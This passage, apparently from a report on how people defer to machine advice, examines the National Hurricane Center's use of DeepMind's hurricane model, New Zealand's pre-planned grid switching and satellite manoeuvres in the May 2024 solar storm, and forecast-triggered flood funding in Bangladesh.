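Those 2026 figures are preliminary and do not cover the whole season, which ends on 30 November. The Center published its own verification of the 2025 season in March 2026. The 2026 figures are also more informative about the Pacific than the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over as El Niño Stifles Storms* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

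### Why the Center called its own forecast the best

In the Q&A, Hogsett encourages the public to focus on the official forecast, saying that verification shows it to be "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". The verification report refers readers to the Q&A, but its own tables show DeepMind's track forecasts beating the official forecast.

The most likely explanation is that Hogsett was describing a longer record. He refers to results over many storms and says that evaluating a new model takes a long time. Cangialosi and colleagues also compare forecasts from 2023 to 2025, when the official track forecast was about 5 per cent more skilful than the best individual model, ECMWF's. That comparison excludes DeepMind's model because it had run for only part of one season. Over the same three years, the official forecast also changed less from one cycle to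 the next than the leading models did, but nobody had scored DeepMind's model on this either.

Hogsett's claim was therefore a fair summary of the models the Center had used for years, but it was wrong about Atlantic and eastern Pacific tracks in 2025. It also had a practical purpose, because people who pick a favourite model from the internet may pick a bad one, and an official who wants them to heed warnings has good reason to direct them to a single forecast. But an agency that justifies this by claiming the highest accuracy loses its justification when a model does better. Whichever model is ahead, the agency could instead truthfully say that the official forecast is the one that accounts for all the guidance, comes with warnings, and has a named person behind it.

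In their October 2026 discussion of Isaias, the Center's forecasters called DeepMind's ensemble mean and HCCA "our best performing track guidance this year".

### What forecasters add

#### Consistency

A model's forecast track for a storm can shift a long way from one run to the next, then shift back six hours later. Counties can't start and cancel evacuations that quickly, so the Center's forecasters usually wait to see whether a change persists. Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in September 2026, is an example.

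On 29 August Lowell was a weak storm far east of Hawaii. The models had split into three groups, mainly over how a neighbouring storm, Karina, would affect it. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Lowell Discussion Number 9* (2026), forecaster Beven noted that the European model had "flip-flopped" into the westward group, which included DeepMind, and rated confidence in the forecast as low. Twelve hours later, in *Tropical Storm Lowell Discussion Number 11* (2026), forecaster Gibbs blended HCCA, DeepMind and the Center's previous forecast.

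Including the previous forecast smooths the track but makes the forecast slower to reflect real changes. Suppose a forecaster gives half the weight to the newest model run and half to her last forecast, and the model's track jumps by 100 miles. If the jump is an error that disappears in the next run, her forecast moves by only 50 miles before it starts to return. If the storm really is going to pass 100 miles further east, her forecast is 50 miles short at first, 25 miles short after six hours and 12.5 miles short after twelve hours, which is a third of the lead time of a hurricane warning. When the track jumps, she doesn't yet know whether the shift is real, so she can't tell whether smoothing will make her forecast more or less accurate.

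Lowell's actual track moved well to the east in the last three days as the storm approached Hawaii. Local 10 reports that DeepMind had the smallest average track error for the storm, but its forecasts jumped around erratically before settling on the eastward trend, while the Center shifted its forecast track gradually. Franklin, who made the comparison, judged that the official forecast had homed in on the correct path sooner. Both findings can be true because average error reveals little about when the more accurate forecasts were made.

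The official forecast was not always so steady. Between Beven's discussion and Gibbs's, the Center moved its forecast of Lowell's position for the evening of 3 September (UTC) by roughly 200 miles, almost entirely because it now expected the storm to travel faster. A programme could also smooth DeepMind's forecasts by averaging the last few runs. A fair test of the forecasters' contribution would therefore compare the official forecast with a smoothed version of the model as well as the raw one. If the smoothed version were as steady as the official forecast and remained more accurate, consistency would no longer be a reason to depart from it.

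#### Knowledge of a model's weak spots

ECMWF's own AI model forecast tracks very well in 2025 but did no better on intensity than a simple baseline. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes much of the weakness on intensity to the model's training on coarse global data, in which hurricanes look weaker than they are. DeepMind avoided the problem by including recorded storm intensities in its model's training. A forecaster who knows this can use the ECMWF model for a storm's track and disregard its wind forecasts. Someone who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts had been good could prepare for a much weaker storm than the one that arrives.

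This knowledge goes out of date quickly. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that, in tests on 2025 storms, cut the AI model's intensity error by a factor of three. The correction applies to its single forecast but not yet to its ensemble, so forecasters now have to reconsider how much to trust the single forecast's intensity but still distrust the ensemble's. DeepMind also updated its storm-tracking software in the middle of the 2025 season. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, points out in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that physics-based models change once a year at most, while AI models may change within weeks.

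A model with a low average track error can still get a storm's timing wrong. During Hurricane Erin in August 2025, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall but missed the timing of the storm's turn out to sea, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). Track error is the distance between the storm's forecast and actual positions, so a forecast that has the storm on the right path but 60 miles behind its true position has the same error as one that puts it 60 miles to the side, even though the first is wrong about when the storm will arrive and the second is wrong about where.

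Forecasters can often trace a physics-based model's mistake to something it got wrong about the atmosphere, but a learned model's mistakes are harder to explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that he was uncomfortable not knowing why DeepMind's model gets the right answer. Forecasters can learn the model's weaknesses from its past forecasts, but those won't reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet.

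People still add accuracy most clearly in forecasting *rapid intensification*, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's winds within 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, the Center's forecasters detected a higher share of these episodes than the models available to them in real time. In 2025, DeepMind's ensemble predicted them better than the other probability models two to three days ahead, but it performed poorly at shorter lead times, when aircraft and satellite observations of the storm help forecasters most.

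#### Communication

Late on 2 September, Hurricane Lowell had winds of 125 knots and the models disagreed about when it would turn north. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 28* (2026), forecaster Blake described the forecast for the following week as low-confidence. He told people in Hawaii that it was too soon to determine the impacts, but a good time to check their hurricane plans and supplies. As the model guidance shifted east over the following days, the Center issued a hurricane warning for Kauai County (reproduced in Zoom Earth's *Major Hurricane Lowell 2026*, 2026).

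An ensemble could have given the probability that Lowell would hit Kauai, but not how high that probability must be before people should check their supplies or board up their houses, because that depends on what people want to achieve.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and struck Jamaica a week later with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives a preliminary count of 93 deaths across the Caribbean, including 45 in Jamaica.

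The forecast was hard because the winds steering the hurricane were weak and the models disagreed widely. The GFS wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica, which raised the model's average error for the whole Atlantic season by 20 to 30 per cent in forecasts four to seven days ahead. According to Hogsett, the AI models settled early on the likely track and intensity.

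Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, the Center forecast a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. Four days before, its track was only 11 miles off. It gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would come ashore as a Category 5. Norcross, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, credits a consistent run of Google forecasts with encouraging the Center to predict Category 5 explicitly. (He discloses that he had a small role in designing how Google presents the model to the public.)

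It is hard to say how much DeepMind contributed to this, since nobody knows what the forecasters would have written without it. Reinhart, a senior specialist at the Center, reports that DeepMind was comparable to the official forecast on track or slightly better, and far ahead of every other individual model. On intensity, the official forecast beat all the guidance through 96 hours, including DeepMind, so the forecasters cannot have merely copied it. Most plausibly, DeepMind helped them discard the models that were wrong about Jamaica and made an extreme forecast easier to defend, while their own reading of the storm improved the wind forecast.

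People who want the Center to follow DeepMind could cite Melissa's track, while those who want forecasters to keep adjusting its forecasts could cite the storm's intensity. Hogsett himself warns against judging a tool by one storm.

### Deferring to an adviser that is better on average

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center already defer to DeepMind's model to varying degrees when they move their tracks towards its track because it has been the best guidance all year. In 2026, the Center placed one of its tracks for Iselle, a weakening Pacific storm, closest to DeepMind's ensemble mean. For Hurricane Polo that October, it leaned towards the AI models and the HCCA consensus even though the models disagreed unusually widely about the storm's speed. The Center could make the practice more uniform by adopting DeepMind's output outright, blending it with other models by rule, or following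 it unless the forecaster states a reason not to.

Adopting the model's output unchanged would have cut the Center's average track error in 2025 by about 15 miles at 72 hours in the Atlantic and by 25 miles at five days in the eastern Pacific, but it would have made the eastern Pacific intensity forecasts worse. The official forecast would also have jumped whenever the model's forecast did from one run to the next, and nobody would have corrected the model when aircraft found something its starting data had missed. A forecaster who only copied the model would lose practice and might be unable to take over when it failed. Dependence on Google DeepMind is now a weaker objection, because the company released the code and weights of its 2025 hurricane model in August 2026, so an agency can run that version itself.

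Blending has long been the safer choice because different models' errors partly cancel, but it helps less when one model is much better than the rest. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was 66.5 miles and HCCA's was 87.4. If average errors are a fair guide to their spread and neither forecast is biased, an equal blend of the two beats DeepMind alone only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.48. A blend that gives DeepMind more weight can help at correlations up to about 0.76 (the ratio of the two errors). Above that, any weight on HCCA makes the forecast worse. The correlation may be low enough, since Hogsett says AI and physics-based models err in different ways, but the Center would have to measure it, and measure it again whenever the models in HCCA changed.

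Isaias shows a drawback of blending when the models split into two groups. The physics-based models took the storm towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models took it further east and brought it ashore sooner. On the morning of 7 October the Center moved its track east but kept it west of both DeepMind and HCCA. Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October. Lowry reports an analysis by HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the Center, which found that DeepMind predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead, while the main physics-based ensembles were at least a day late. The Center limited the harm from its lagging track by basing its 7 October coastal watches partly on the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance. Director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that the Center's blended forecast predicted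 Isaias's intensity better than DeepMind's did.

Under the last arrangement, the forecaster would start from DeepMind's track and depart from it only for a reason she could write down. Forecasters already give reasons for their choices. Beven set one Lowell track a little to the north because the storm had jogged that way, and in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Lowell Discussion Number 12* (2026) he called the Canadian model's forecast that the storm would nearly stall unlikely. But those reasons often explain a change from the Center's previous forecast. Under the new arrangement, forecasters would also need a reason to stay close to the previous track.

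The Center could then find out which reasons for departing from the model are good. For every cycle it would store the model's forecast as the forecaster saw it, her own forecast and her reason for any difference. After a season or two it could check whether departures based on fresh aircraft data reduced the error, and whether departures for the sake of continuity did. If good departures reduce the error by 30 miles on average and bad ones increase it by 15, departing reduces the average error as long as more than a third of departures are good. The Center should count storms and not just forecasts, for the reason given earlier, and look at the largest misses as well as the average. Cangialosi and colleagues note that a few very bad cases inflate the Center's own average error. A model with a smaller average error but larger extreme misses could be more dangerous to follow.

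The Center would also need to score the warnings that each policy would have produced, measuring how much of the coast that had hurricane winds was warned in time and how much other coast was warned needlessly. A policy that reduces track error by 15 miles does little for a coastal county if no warning changes, and one that produces a steadier track may do real harm if it delays a warning by twelve hours.

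On present evidence, forecasters should defer more on track than on intensity. DeepMind's record over two seasons and two oceans is enough to make its track the starting point, and forecasters should state their reasons when they depart from it. The Center has matched or beaten the model on intensity, so forecasters have no comparable reason to defer there, and blending remains the better policy. Forecasters still decide the warnings in both cases. A forecaster can accept DeepMind's track in full and still warn a stretch of coast that the track misses if, for example, a fifth of the ensemble's members go there.

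## Power grids and satellites in solar storms: acting on plans made beforehand

Grid operators may know two or three days ahead that a solar storm is coming, but they learn how strong it is only in the last hour, or after it has begun. That is too little time to work out which of a country's transmission lines to switch off. In May 2024, during the strongest solar storm in two decades, New Zealand's grid company used a switching plan that it had designed and tested in 2022, and the power stayed on. The same storm caused thousands of satellites to manoeuvre automatically, following instructions their operators had written beforehand. Most of the satellites survived, but because they all moved at once, collisions in orbit became very hard to predict.

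### From the Sun to a transformer

A *coronal mass ejection* is an eruption of magnetised gas from the Sun. Most take about three days to reach the Earth and the fastest about 15 hours (Parker and Linares, 2024, *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*). When the eruption arrives, it strengthens electric currents in the upper atmosphere, which make the magnetic field at the ground fluctuate. The changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the ground, which drives a *geomagnetically induced current* through long power lines earthed at both ends. The current enters the line through the earth connection of one transformer and returns to the ground through that of another. If the electric field is 1 volt per kilometre along a 200 km line and the whole path has a resistance of 4 ohms, the current is 50 amperes.

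Grid transformers handle alternating current, which reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second. The current induced by a solar storm changes so slowly that it acts almost like direct current and magnetises the transformer's core in one direction. For part of each cycle, the core cannot hold all the magnetic flux, and some leaks into the surrounding metal and heats it. The transformer also distorts the grid's waveform and draws more *reactive power*, which the grid needs to keep its voltage up. A storm can ruin a transformer by overheating it or black out a region by pulling the voltage down.

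The same currents also affect satellites by heating the thin upper atmosphere. The heated gas expands upward, so its density at a satellite's height can rise more than tenfold in a storm. The extra drag lowers the satellite's orbit.

### What a G5 alert means

The US Space Weather Prediction Center, part of NOAA, grades storms from G1 (minor) to G5 (extreme). The grades follow the Kp index, which runs from 0 to 9 and summarises how much the magnetic field fluctuates over three hours at 13 observatories around the world. G1 starts at a Kp of 5 and each further grade adds one point, so G5 means a Kp of 9. According to NOAA's scale, G1 conditions occur on about 900 days of an 11-year solar cycle, G4 on about 60 and G5 on about four. This worldwide index is only a rough guide to the current in a particular transformer, which also depends on the local magnetic field, the rock underneath and the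 layout of the power lines.

When telescopes show an eruption leaving the Sun, forecasters estimate when it will reach Earth and issue a watch. They cannot yet tell how strong the storm will be, because that depends largely on the direction of the magnetic field inside the eruption. A southward field links up with the Earth's and lets in far more energy. In May 2024, the first direct measurements came from ACE and DSCOVR, two spacecraft at a point called L1, about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun. Gas moving at 400 km a second covers that distance in about an hour, and gas moving at 800 km a second takes about half an hour. Forecasters can use that time to issue a warning that a storm is imminent. An alert comes last, when magnetometers on the ground show that the storm has passed a threshold. A grid operator who waits for a G5 alert will therefore not act until an extreme storm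 is already under way.

Forecasts made earlier can be badly wrong about a storm's strength. The Center publishes a daily three-day forecast of *ap*, a linear-scale version of Kp. In the May 2024 storm, *ap* reached 400, the top of its scale. Parker and Linares found that even the forecast issued that day was 100 to 300 points too low for the initial rise. Once the storm had mostly passed, the forecast was much too high. They attribute both errors to a method that assumes the near future will resemble the present.

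### AI in space weather forecasting

Physics-based simulation can be too slow to help. *Risk Mitigation and Resiliency Depend on Accurate and Reliable Space Weather Forecasting* (Berger, 2026) points out that one detailed model needs 35 hours on 1,800 processor cores to follow a single eruption to the Earth, while fast eruptions arrive in 14 to 24 hours. Machine learning is attractive partly because it is faster. *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (Upendran and Ferdousi, 2026) divides the uses of machine learning into inferring the state of a system from observations, predicting how that state will change, and emulating other models.

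Britain has begun putting such tools into service. *Implementing an Operational Cloud‐Based Now‐ and Forecasting System for Space Weather* (Beggan, Eastwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run in full since March 2024 and updates every five minutes. A machine-learning model called SPIDER uses measurements from L1 to forecast the magnetic field at three British observatories 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Conventional software then combines that forecast with a map of ground conductivity to calculate currents at more than 1,200 points in the grid. Three other machine-learning models estimate the chances of particular events, such as a sudden storm onset in the next four hours.

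The storm of May 2024 was the system's first big test. *UK strengthens defenses against severe solar storms*, published by UKRI, the research agency that funded the work, says that the system identified the substations where transformer alarms later went off. Its estimates of the currents were less reliable. Beggan and colleagues report that a later calculation, using more magnetometers and a better map of the ground, gave much lower peaks. Just before 6 p.m. Universal Time, SPIDER forecast low currents for the next half-hour and a physics-based model forecast higher ones. Half an hour later, the currents the system calculated from ground measurements fell between the two forecasts.

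Gaps in the data caused a subtler problem with the model for sudden onsets. The software first estimates the probability that a shock has passed the L1 spacecraft. Forecasters should consult its estimate of whether a sudden onset will follow at the ground only if that probability exceeds 0.7. As the May storm began, missing measurements held the probability of a shock at about 0.5 while the estimate for a sudden onset stood at about 0.9, so a forecaster who followed the rule would have ignored a correct warning.

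SPIDER needs two unbroken hours of data. If gaps in the live feed were left unfilled, it could produce a forecast less than 1 per cent of the time. Filling gaps of up to five minutes raises that to 75 per cent. An operator who took a missing forecast to mean calm conditions would make an omission error. Sudden onsets are also hard for learned models to predict, even with good data. Smith, Rae and colleagues (2024) tested one that captured several kinds of magnetic activity in Britain but predicted onsets poorly.

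In 2026, UKRI said five British models, for satellites and aviation as well as the grid, were moving into operational use at the Met Office, with full integration expected by the end of the year. In July 2025, China's weather agency unveiled Fengyu, a single AI model meant to cover the whole chain of space weather forecasting, according to PreventionWeb's *“Fengyu” of CMA, a full-chain AI forecasting model for space weather released* (2025).

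Much of the rest is research. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a machine-learning system that predicts where damage is likely 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, about as much notice as measurements at L1 allow. Earlier warnings require evidence from the Sun itself. *AI Spots Hidden Solar Storm Signs 9 Hours Early* (Tognetti, 2026) describes a New Jersey Institute of Technology tool that detects signs of solar storms nine hours early. *New research takes first step toward advance warnings of space weather* (Merket, 2026) describes another tool that combines AI with a physical model and might eventually give weeks of notice. *Improving Alerts of Hazardous Solar Gusts* (Stanley, 2026) covers a new model that forecasts solar wind speed four days ahead, but speed alone doesn't determine how strong a storm will be.

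Few research models are ready to run in a forecasting office. *Review of Machine Learning Models for Solar Energetic Particle Prediction* (2026) covers 24 models that forecast bursts of high-energy particles from the Sun, which endanger astronauts and electronics. Some depend on data unavailable in real time. Most of the others can use live data, but few come with software that keeps working when the data are interrupted.

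### A switching plan for New Zealand

The software that mattered most to New Zealand during the solar storm of May 2024 had been run two years earlier. After a solar storm in November 2001 damaged a transformer in Dunedin beyond repair, Transpower, which owns and operates the national grid, wrote a procedure for protecting transformers in the lower South Island. Later modelling showed that this was not enough, because in an extreme storm between 13 and 35 per cent of the country's transformers, spread over both islands, would carry damaging currents for long periods.

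*Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5 Storm*, by Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, describes how researchers and operators designed a replacement plan in Transpower's simulation room in August 2022. The researchers proposed lines to disconnect, and the operators immediately tried each proposal in their network simulator to see whether the grid would stay stable and keep supplying power. When the operators suggested a change, the researchers ran it through their model of induced currents. Some of the best candidates were lines that formed the only direct link between two substations. The researchers would not have thought of removing those, but the operators could tell which ones the grid could do without.

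The finished plan disconnects 24 lines and one transformer winding. In simulation, it reduced the average induced current across the network by 16 per cent and lowered it at 27 of the 30 transformers most at risk. The researchers also simulated storms with differently oriented magnetic fields and found the same transformers in danger each time, so one plan could work for all of these storms. Transpower trained its control-room staff and brought the plan into use in mid-2023.

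Control room staff cannot check a calculation of induced currents during a storm, so they rely on the model when they open the lines. But this deference was arranged in advance. Engineers had questioned the model's results for each line when they had time to, and staff had practised the steps. If software had produced an unfamiliar list of 24 lines during the storm, an operator with ten minutes to approve it would have had little basis for rejecting it.

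### How 79 minutes passed

The storm reached the Earth at about 17:00 UT on 10 May, early morning on 11 May in New Zealand. At 17:28 a transformer at South Dunedin tripped out. Sulphur deposits flaking off inside the transformer, rather than the storm, probably caused the electrical flashover that tripped it. The Space Weather Prediction Center issued a G4 alert at 17:44. Transpower watched the situation for about three more hours, declared a grid emergency at about 21:00 and carried out the South Island part of the plan between 21:08 and 21:17, leaving the North Island part for G5.

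| Time (UT) | What happened | Minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 22:54 | The storm crosses the G5 threshold | – |
| 23:34 | The Center issues its G5 alert | 40 |
| 23:43 | The alert email reaches New Zealand | 9 |
| 00:01 | Transpower declares a G5 grid emergency | 18 |
| 00:03 | North Island switching begins | 2 |
| 00:13 | North Island switching ends | 10 |

The North Island was protected 79 minutes after the storm reached the threshold. The first 49 minutes passed before anyone in New Zealand received the alert, and the switching took ten. Transpower could have saved at most 20 minutes by letting the email start the switching without a declaration, but staff would have lost the chance to compare the plan with the grid's actual condition first.

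Staff needed that moment because some lines were already out for maintenance and the network differed in other ways from the one in the simulation room. The plan allows them to change the list of disconnections to suit such conditions, and the changes they made on 10 and 11 May did not exactly match the written list.

The delay did little harm, but mainly because of the storm's timing. The fastest magnetic changes in the South Island came at about 08:50 and 12:29 on 11 May, more than eight hours after the switching was complete. In the North Island, the largest spike came at 22:37, before the storm had reached the G5 threshold, so even an instant alert would have been too late. The induced current at the main North Island transformer the researchers examined was fairly low during that spike, but a stronger storm with the same timing could have done damage before the trigger was met.

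A better trigger would therefore help more than faster paperwork. Transpower could protect the North Island at G4, as it did the South Island. On NOAA's figures, that would mean switching lines off on about 60 days of a solar cycle instead of four, and each time the grid would have fewer spare routes if another line failed. Transpower could also act on its own sensors, which measured induced currents at more than 70 transformers during the storm, or on a forecast from L1 data. After the storm, the New Zealand electricity industry asked for reliable forecasts, ideally two hours ahead, and noted that the country had no space weather service of its own. L1 measurements can't give two hours' warning, so such a forecast would have to rely partly on solar observations that researchers are still learning to use.

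### What the plan achieved

The researchers had always expected the largest currents at Halfway Bush, the other main substation in Dunedin. Losing the South Dunedin transformer made things worse because its share of the current had to reach ground by another path. Mac Manus and colleagues modelled the peak current through one Halfway Bush transformer, with and without the plan and the failure.

| | South Dunedin transformer working | South Dunedin transformer out |
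|---|---|---|
| Without the plan | 140 A | 200 A |
| With the plan | 51 A | 102 A |

The measured peak was 99 amperes, very close to the 102 that the model gave for what actually happened. The plan seems to have halved the current, and it left the transformer better off than it would have been in an intact network with no plan. Nobody can measure what the current would have been without the plan, but the model's accuracy at this transformer makes its figure of 200 amperes believable. At Invercargill, further south, the model gave currents much larger than those measured. The comparison slightly overstates the plan's effect, because the modelled network with the plan also reflects line outages that had other causes.

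The benefit at Halfway Bush came from the South Island switching, which staff finished more than two hours before the G5 alert. The North Island switching did not contribute, because the model treats the two islands' grids as electrically separate. In the North Island, the modelled peak current fell by an average of 10 amperes at ten earthed substations and rose by an average of 3 amperes at 11 others.

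Across the country, the plan lowered the peak current at 30 substations and raised it at 14. The increases were small and fell on transformers that already carried little current. Someone still had to decide that adding 3 amperes in one place was worth removing 12 in another. That is a judgement about aims, and Transpower could make it in 2022 with its own engineers present.

The plan could not have listed the transformer failure in advance, but its designers had left enough margin for the plan to work anyway. Because the switching was already planned, people were free to think about the failure. Within 90 minutes of the G5 declaration, about 190 people from the electricity industry and the University of Otago met online to discuss, among other things, whether more transformers were in danger.

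The industry's review also found that the plan needed criteria for deciding when a storm has passed and normal operation can resume. Without them, staff must decide on the spot how long to run a weakened grid, using a forecast that, in this storm, stayed far too high after the danger had mostly passed.

The plan might not be enough in a much larger storm. The researchers' extreme scenario is about ten times as strong as the May 2024 storm. If currents grew in proportion, the same transformer would carry about 1,000 amperes even with the plan in force. Transpower and the researchers are therefore considering installing devices that block induced currents and splitting the grid into separate islands. Splitting the grid is more drastic than opening 24 lines, so staff would want to be surer of the forecast first.

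### North America's earlier start

Grid operators in the United States and Canada took milder steps and took them sooner. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, and these require operators to have procedures for geomagnetic storms. The Space Weather Prediction Center telephoned the regional coordinators on a dedicated hotline six hours before the storm began, according to NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event* (2024). (Another NERC document, *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024), dates the call to 12 May, which must be a slip, since the storm arrived on the 10th.)

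Operators scheduled extra generation, cancelled some maintenance and watched induced currents more closely. Many also declared "conservative operations". *Preparing for geomagnetic storms*, from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that monitors compliance, explains that this means delaying planned outages and asking owners to return equipment to service. New Zealand's operators took lines out of service, which reduces the current through vulnerable transformers. North America's tried to keep as many lines in service as possible, and extra lines and generators help hold the voltage up when transformers draw more reactive power.

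The cost-loss rule helps explain the difference in timing. Postponing maintenance for a day causes little disruption, so it is worth doing even if the storm may turn out weak. Opening lines leaves a grid with less in reserve, so operators have reason to wait for stronger evidence. An organisation can therefore authorise a series of steps in advance, starting the least disruptive on an uncertain forecast and waiting for measurements before taking the most disruptive.

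Operators also had procedures to follow once the storm had begun. At a nuclear plant in the north-eastern United States, operators reduced the unit's output because of high induced current in a transformer, as their procedure required. Olson (2026) reports in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* that currents exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions, but the review found only five notable equipment events, including that reduction. The grid served all its customers throughout the storm.

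NERC credits the early call with allowing more preparation, which is plausible, but it is harder to say how much the preparation helped. NERC's review found that measured currents agreed well with models, but it has no equivalent of New Zealand's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and NERC was reviewing procedures that its own standards require. Olson also warns that currents can peak at the same moment over a wide area and pull down voltages in many places together. Local procedures may not handle this well, because the neighbours a utility plans to import help from may need help too.

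### The Starlink launch of February 2022

Satellite operators also have to decide in advance how severe a storm to allow for. On 3 February 2022, SpaceX launched 49 Starlink internet satellites into an orbit that came within about 210 km of the ground. The company starts its satellites low so that any that fail their first checks soon fall and burn up instead of becoming debris. Forecasters expected a minor storm. As the storm increased drag, SpaceX turned the satellites edge-on to the thin air and put them in a safe mode. Most could not leave safe mode to begin climbing, and 38 of the 49 were lost.

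Before the launch, the company's engineers ran many simulations with NRLMSISE-00, a widely used model that estimates atmospheric density from past observations. This is faster than simulating the physics but sometimes less accurate. The model's two main space weather inputs represent solar radiation and geomagnetic activity, so an error in the forecast of either causes an error in the predicted drag.

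Later in 2022, Tzu-Wei Fang of the Space Weather Prediction Center and colleagues, some of them from SpaceX, compared NRLMSISE-00 with the Center's physics-based model. The physics-based model showed density rising by 50 to 125 per cent at heights between 200 and 400 km, and the simulations before the launch had tended to underestimate the effect. On this account, the storm destroyed the satellites, and the danger was not apparent beforehand because of errors in the drag model.

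Other researchers doubted that the storm explained so much. Tong Dang and colleagues calculated a rise of only about 20 to 30 per cent at 210 km, though over 60 per cent in some regions. Mike Hapgood and colleagues stressed that conditions had been far from extreme. If a disturbance of that size could bring down most of the satellites in a launch, they had very little margin at that height.

The two explanations are compatible, since a thin margin is dangerous only when something uses it up. SpaceX controlled the margin. G1 conditions occur on roughly a fifth of days over a solar cycle, so the company would have lost many launch days if it had refused to launch whenever forecasters expected a minor storm. A higher starting orbit would have allowed for errors in both the forecast and the drag model, but failed satellites would have stayed up longer. SpaceX had to decide before launch how to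 weigh debris against lost satellites, because its controllers had few useful options once the satellites were in orbit.

### Thousands of satellites moving at once

In the May 2024 solar storm, the satellites in higher orbits had enough altitude to recover, and many did so without waiting for a human command. When drag lowers a Starlink satellite too far, its software fires the thrusters to raise it again. SpaceX has in effect authorised every such manoeuvre in advance.

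Parker and Linares measured the result from public tracking data, counting a manoeuvre whenever a satellite rose by more than 100 metres within three hours. Before the storm, about 300 of nearly 10,000 working satellites in low orbit were manoeuvring. Afterwards thousands were, and at one point nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit were manoeuvring, most of them Starlinks. Nothing similar happened in the great storm of October 2003, when far fewer satellites were in orbit.

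For each satellite the response was sensible. One Earth-observation satellite that Parker and Linares followed sank 38 metres a day before the storm and 180 metres a day during it. A fleet that drifted apart at such rates would lose the spacing it needs to provide a service. The automatic system didn't save every satellite. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Pre-conditioning of Intense Space Weather* (2024) examines a dozen that came down around the time of the storm. But most active satellites were largely unharmed. The drag also pulled debris out of orbit faster, which makes low orbit a little safer in the long run.

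The problem was predicting collisions. Tracking agencies usually project every object's path seven days ahead and look for close approaches. Small changes in height quickly make those projections inaccurate, because a lower satellite circles the Earth faster. By orbital mechanics, a satellite that sinks steadily by 180 metres in a day instead of 38 ends the day roughly 10 km ahead of its predicted position. One that raises its orbit by 100 metres is about 14 km behind a day later.

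Operators are supposed to tell the agencies about planned manoeuvres, but in May 2024 they could hardly have given more than a few hours' notice, because even the previous day's forecasts had missed the storm's strength. Parker and Linares conclude that the drag and the mass manoeuvre together made it very difficult or impossible to identify possible collisions during the storm and for days afterwards. The agencies had to start again from the satellites' new positions. An operator who kept relying on collision warnings in that period would have been deferring to a system whose inputs were no longer accurate.

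Transpower ran its own network and had simulated all its disconnections together. Nobody has similar authority over low orbit, where a rule that works well for one satellite can cause trouble when thousands follow it on the same afternoon. Most of the manoeuvres came from SpaceX's fleet, though, so some coordination was possible. The company could simulate how its whole fleet would respond to a severe storm, give the tracking agencies the rule its satellites follow, and stagger the manoeuvres where the orbits allow. The agencies would still need forecasts of the upper atmosphere's density, which the Met Office began producing operationally in October 2025 (Pack, 2025). But better forecasts will not prevent another mass manoeuvre if every satellite keeps the same instructions.

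## Floods, fires and emergency calls: how responders use machine advice

Transpower could test its switching plan two years ahead because it owned the network and knew which lines it could open. Relief agencies can prepare similarly for some floods by agreeing beforehand which forecast will trigger funding and what they will buy with it. Fire commanders and emergency dispatchers can settle less in advance because they don't know which way the next fire will turn or what the next caller will say.

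### Releasing money before a flood

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster. Under *anticipatory action*, they arrange it before the flood season. Forecasters explain what they can predict and how often they have been right, a funder promises a sum, and the agencies list what they would do with it and how many days they would need. They all then agree on a trigger for releasing the money. This authorises the spending in advance, so nobody has to argue about the forecast while the river is rising.

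The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has such a scheme for the Jamuna, the main channel of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh. In 2020 it had two triggers, both tied to a gauge at Bahadurabad:

- **Get ready.** GloFAS, a European system that runs an ensemble of physics-based river forecasts, gives a chance of more than 50 per cent that the flow will exceed a one-in-five-year level for three days. The forecast can look up to ten days ahead.
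- **Act.** Bangladesh's own flood forecasting centre predicts, up to five days ahead, that the water will rise more than 85 cm above the official danger level.

The GloFAS forecast passed the first threshold on 4 July 2020, and the national forecast passed the second on 11 July. CERF gave three UN agencies $5.2 million for cash payments, farming supplies and hygiene kits. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households by mobile phone, mostly before the flood peaked. CERF used the scheme again in July 2024, releasing about $6.2 million.

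Like the North American grid operators, the agencies take the cheapest steps first, on weaker evidence. If the GloFAS probabilities are accurate, a flood forecast just above 50 per cent will be wrong almost half the time. Under the cost-loss rule, such a forecast is good enough to justify checking lists of recipients and their phone numbers, but paying out should wait for better evidence. Paying out on a false alarm uses money that the fund might need for a real flood later in the season, although poor households still benefit from the cash.

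Ashley Pople, an economist then at Oxford, and her colleagues surveyed households after the 2020 flood. Those that had received the cash were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a day without eating than similar households that had not. This is good evidence that the money helped, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early, because no group in the study received the same sum after the flood.

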